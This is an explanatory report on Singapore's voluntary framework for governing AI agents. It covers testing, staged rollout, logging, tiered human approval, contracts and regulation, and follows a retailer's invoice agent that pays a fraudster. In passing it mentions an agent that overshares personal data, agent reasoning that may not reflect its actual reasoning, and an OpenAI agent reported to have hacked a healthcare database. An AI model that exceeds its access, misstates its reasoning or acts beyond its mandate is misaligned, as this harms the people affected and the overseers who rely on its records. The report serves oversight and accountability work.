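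Records of the agent's steps make test failures easier to fix. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details the application did not need. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had. These two faults call for different instructions. However, IMDA warns that written reasoning may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

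After testing, a deployer can release the agent gradually to limit the damage from problems the tests missed. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech began building central logging for a wider release to other agencies and eventually to contractors. Tight limits can partly make up for logging that is not ready yet. The retailer might let its agent only draft payments for a month, then let it pay up to 500 euros to established accounts. People would handle payments to changed accounts until the retailer had evidence that the agent could.

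### Operation and changes

While an agent is in use, its users need to know what it can and cannot do. Workday, which sells business software, gives its staff factsheets about its own agents. One agent may review candidates against a job's requirements but may not make hiring decisions. This transparency helps staff notice when something is wrong, such as the agent rejecting a candidate.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, worse performance or a new law. Small changes to the instructions may get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. But a small change in wording can have a large effect. For example, deleting the sentence "telephone the supplier before changing bank details" removes the retailer's main protection against this fraud. Sorting changes by what they allow the agent to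 do would be safer than sorting them by how much text they alter.

### Incidents and retirement

After an incident, IMDA wants the deployer to be able to halt the agent, pass the problem to a person and switch to a fallback. Nobody should be able to delete the records of what went wrong. The retailer can do most of this alone, but it needs the agent's configuration from the system provider and an explanation of the false reply from the checking service's vendor. The retailer should also warn other suppliers whose details the agent recently changed.

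IMDA says little about retiring agents beyond removing identities that an organisation no longer needs. Removing them matters because a forgotten agent with a working login can still send money. Payments it scheduled can also go out after it is switched off. The retailer should also copy its logs from the provider's platform before the contract ends, and decide who will answer if a supplier complains a year later about a payment by the old agent. If a replacement agent inherits the old one's memory, somebody should check the contents first, because they may include the fraudster's account number.

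### Decisions that are hard to repair

A company can add most safeguards late, but they then help only with future actions. It can no longer make some of the records and agreements it failed to make earlier.

| Early decision | What the retailer may never recover | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents share one login | Which agent took each past action | Give each agent its own identity from now on |
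| The log has no field for the source of a new account number | Where past changes came from, unless the emails survive | Add the field and search old mailboxes |
| Nobody records who set the payment limit | Reliable evidence of who decided, and why | Ask people what they remember |
| Nobody keeps old versions of the agent's instructions | The chance to rerun the agent as it was | Save every version from now on |
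| The contract gives no right to the vendor's records | Whatever the vendor has since deleted | Negotiate, or ask a court for what remains |

An organization can also gradually lose control of an agent without deciding to give it up. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do a task once agents have taken it over. If nobody at the retailer can process invoices by hand, switching off the agent will also stop payments to honest suppliers, so the finance director may hesitate to switch it off. The retailer could avoid this by having staff process a few dozen invoices themselves each month.

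### Different combinations for different risks

The automation company Dayos uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Before deploying it, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could feasibly review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers. The accountability row in the table is partly inferred, because Dayos names reviewers but not who answers for a mistake.

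| | Tier 1: 60% of tickets | Tier 2: 30% of tickets | Tier 3: 10% of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Password resets, access requests | Failed connections between systems, updates to the list of accounts | Security changes, new software for live systems |
| Transparency | The user sees what the agent proposes | An engineer sees a diagnosis and a proposed fix | People need to know that these tasks are closed to the agent |
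| Traceability | The agent's reasoning and a confidence score for every action | The diagnosis and the engineer's approval | The engineers' own records |
| Accountability | Whoever allowed the agent to act alone | The engineer who approves, and whoever chose the tier | The engineers who do the work |
| Control | The user can object, and staff can reverse the action later | Nothing happens without an engineer's approval | The agent cannot act |

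In Tier 1, Dayos relies on records and reversibility instead of prior approval by an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section of tickets every two weeks. In Tier 2, the engineer provides the control, so the agent's diagnosis has to be clear enough for a busy person to judge. The agent's records matter least in Tier 3, where the agent takes no actions.

Dayos argues that mistakes in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That seems too optimistic for access requests. If the agent gives an impostor access to a file, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the impostor may already have read the file. Asking the user to confirm the fix would not help either, because the user is the impostor.

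The audits may also miss rare errors. Suppose the agent closes 600 Tier 1 tickets in two weeks and mishandles six of them, and the reviewer checks 30 at random. The sample has only about a 27% chance of including any of the six. That may be tolerable for errors like slow password resets, but it is too low for any error that needs a quick response.

Scoring the invoice agent's actions one at a time would also be risky. Changing an account number determines where a payment goes, and a payment belongs in Tier 2 or 3. Scored alone, the change would look like Tier 1, because an employee can change the number back in seconds. The retailer should therefore score the two actions together and require approval for the change.

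### Dividing the work inside a company

IMDA suggests that senior managers set the permitted uses and limits, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, for example, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports and divides the work among four groups. The last column applies the same division to the retailer.

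| Role at PwC | What the role covers | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate, and remains accountable for it and for human oversight | Finance director |
| Technology risk team | Advises on risks, access rights and controls | Security or internal control staff |
| AI Factory, the development team | Builds and maintains the system, and watches for changes to the model | IT staff, working with the system provider |
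| Users and subject experts | Check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | Finance employees who approve payments |

This arrangement makes one owner accountable, and ordinary users don't have to discover for themselves that the model has changed. It probably works better for reports than for payments, because a PwC expert can rewrite a weak paragraph before anyone relies on it, but the retailer's employees never see payments under 10,000 euros. The owner is the only person in the last column who clearly answers for the result of those payments.

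The owner also needs to know whether the reviewers are doing their job. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose pattern differs sharply from the others'.

These figures are useful warnings but poor measures of quality. Two reviewers who each see 1,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent, could both have a rejection rate of 1%, even if one rejects the ten frauds and the other rejects ten honest payments and lets every fraud through. If managers set a target for rejections, reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless requests. Planting a few known errors would show the difference between the two reviewers, and response times could then help explain it.

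### What suppliers can provide

A deployer remains answerable for an agent it bought, even when it cannot inspect the agent's inner workings. IMDA advises deployers to use contracts to settle matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to ask suppliers for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. The table applies this advice to the retailer.

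| What the retailer wants | What a supplier can agree to provide | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| To know when the agent changes | Notice of each change, and time to stay on the old version | Proof that the model in service is the one the supplier names |
| To reconstruct a payment | Logs of tool calls, kept for an agreed period | Anything the supplier never recorded |
| To understand a decision | The agent's instructions, tools and data sources | A complete explanation of the model's choice |
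| To limit the agent | Narrow access keys and a working stop function | Control over the supplier's other systems |
| To recover a loss | A performance guarantee and compensation | Money from a bankrupt supplier |

If the model developer may change the model without warning, the system provider cannot honestly guarantee the retailer a month's notice of changes. Each contract in the chain therefore has to contain the commitments needed to fulfil the next. A large bank may be able to insist on this, while a small retailer will probably have to accept standard terms or find another provider.

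A contract can also limit how much a right to compensation is worth. Suppose the retailer pays 600 euros a year for the checking service and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The retailer could recover at most 600 of the 9,400 euros, even if the vendor admitted that its reply was careless. The limit would not reduce what the retailer owes its own supplier.

Where a contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. The deployer might build its own agent, choose another product, or keep the agent away from sensitive data. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own products, because their behavior across several systems may not have been fully tested. MSD can enforce this limit without knowing how the vendor's model works, but it also reduces what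 the agent can do. For example, an agent confined to the invoicing software could prepare a payment but not send it.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes several frameworks, including this one, as non-binding. In May 2026 the MP Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when there were no explicit disclosure requirements. She also asked what would trigger a move to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors.

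In its written answer, MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework's advice on human approval and on telling users that they are dealing with an agent. It said that uses and safeguards were still evolving. It also said that it would monitor how each sector applied the principles and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would trigger an adjustment.

The ministry also said in its answer that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. This is stricter than the framework, which also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. By the ministry's standard, an employee should have reviewed the 9,400-euro payment. The retailer could reasonably say that it had followed one of the arrangements IMDA describes. Neither text is binding, so the difference has no direct legal consequence.

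In July, MDDI (2026) told another MP, Alex Yeo, that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is used, what harm it may do, and whether existing measures work. It added that existing laws cover many AI risks, and that voluntary guidelines can give regulators useful feedback for later policies. When MP Cai Yinzhou asked in August what standard of care applies to deployers and whether rules would become mandatory, MDDI (2026) described the framework's general expectations and referred him to the July answer.

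There is a good argument for starting with guidance. IMDA revised the framework within four months of its launch, which would be hard with a statute, and a premature rule might require approvals that reviewers cannot give properly. But the companies that ignore the advice may be the ones that most need it, and a person harmed by an agent cannot enforce a recommendation and has to rely on general law. IMDA published a discussion paper on civil liability for agents in May, though Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

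Expectations in finance are becoming firmer. In October the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, effective 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions will be accountable for the AI in their services even if another company developed or runs it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. The retailer is not a financial institution, so the guidelines would apply to its bank but not to its invoice agent.

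MAS is also working with companies on a way to check and record an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. Participants have tested it on payments, among other tasks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). This step would provide both control and traceability. But a check on payment size alone would still have let the 9,400 euros through, so the agent's mandate would also have to specify which accounts it may pay.

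The government shifted its position slightly in the autumn. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reports that MPs raised the issue after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database. The minister Tan Kiat How replied that existing rules apply to agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

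In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let others verify an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. The government said it would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). GovTech is already building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. Jasmin Lau, a minister in the same ministry, told Parliament that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us".

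### How far companies follow the advice

Whether voluntary guidance is enough depends partly on how many companies follow it, and the framework offers little evidence on this. Most of its case studies are companies' own accounts of their practices, submitted at IMDA's invitation. They show that the practices are possible, but companies with poor records had little reason to volunteer. Dayos, for example, reports saving 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, but it doesn't report how often its agent makes mistakes.

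The AI Agent Index is more independent, but it covers developers' public documents rather than deployers' daily work. IMDA's new accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, reported in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), could eventually help if the firms publish their findings. We would learn even more by visiting a random sample of deployers, picking a few of their agents' past actions, and asking each company to show who authorised those actions and how it would have stopped them.
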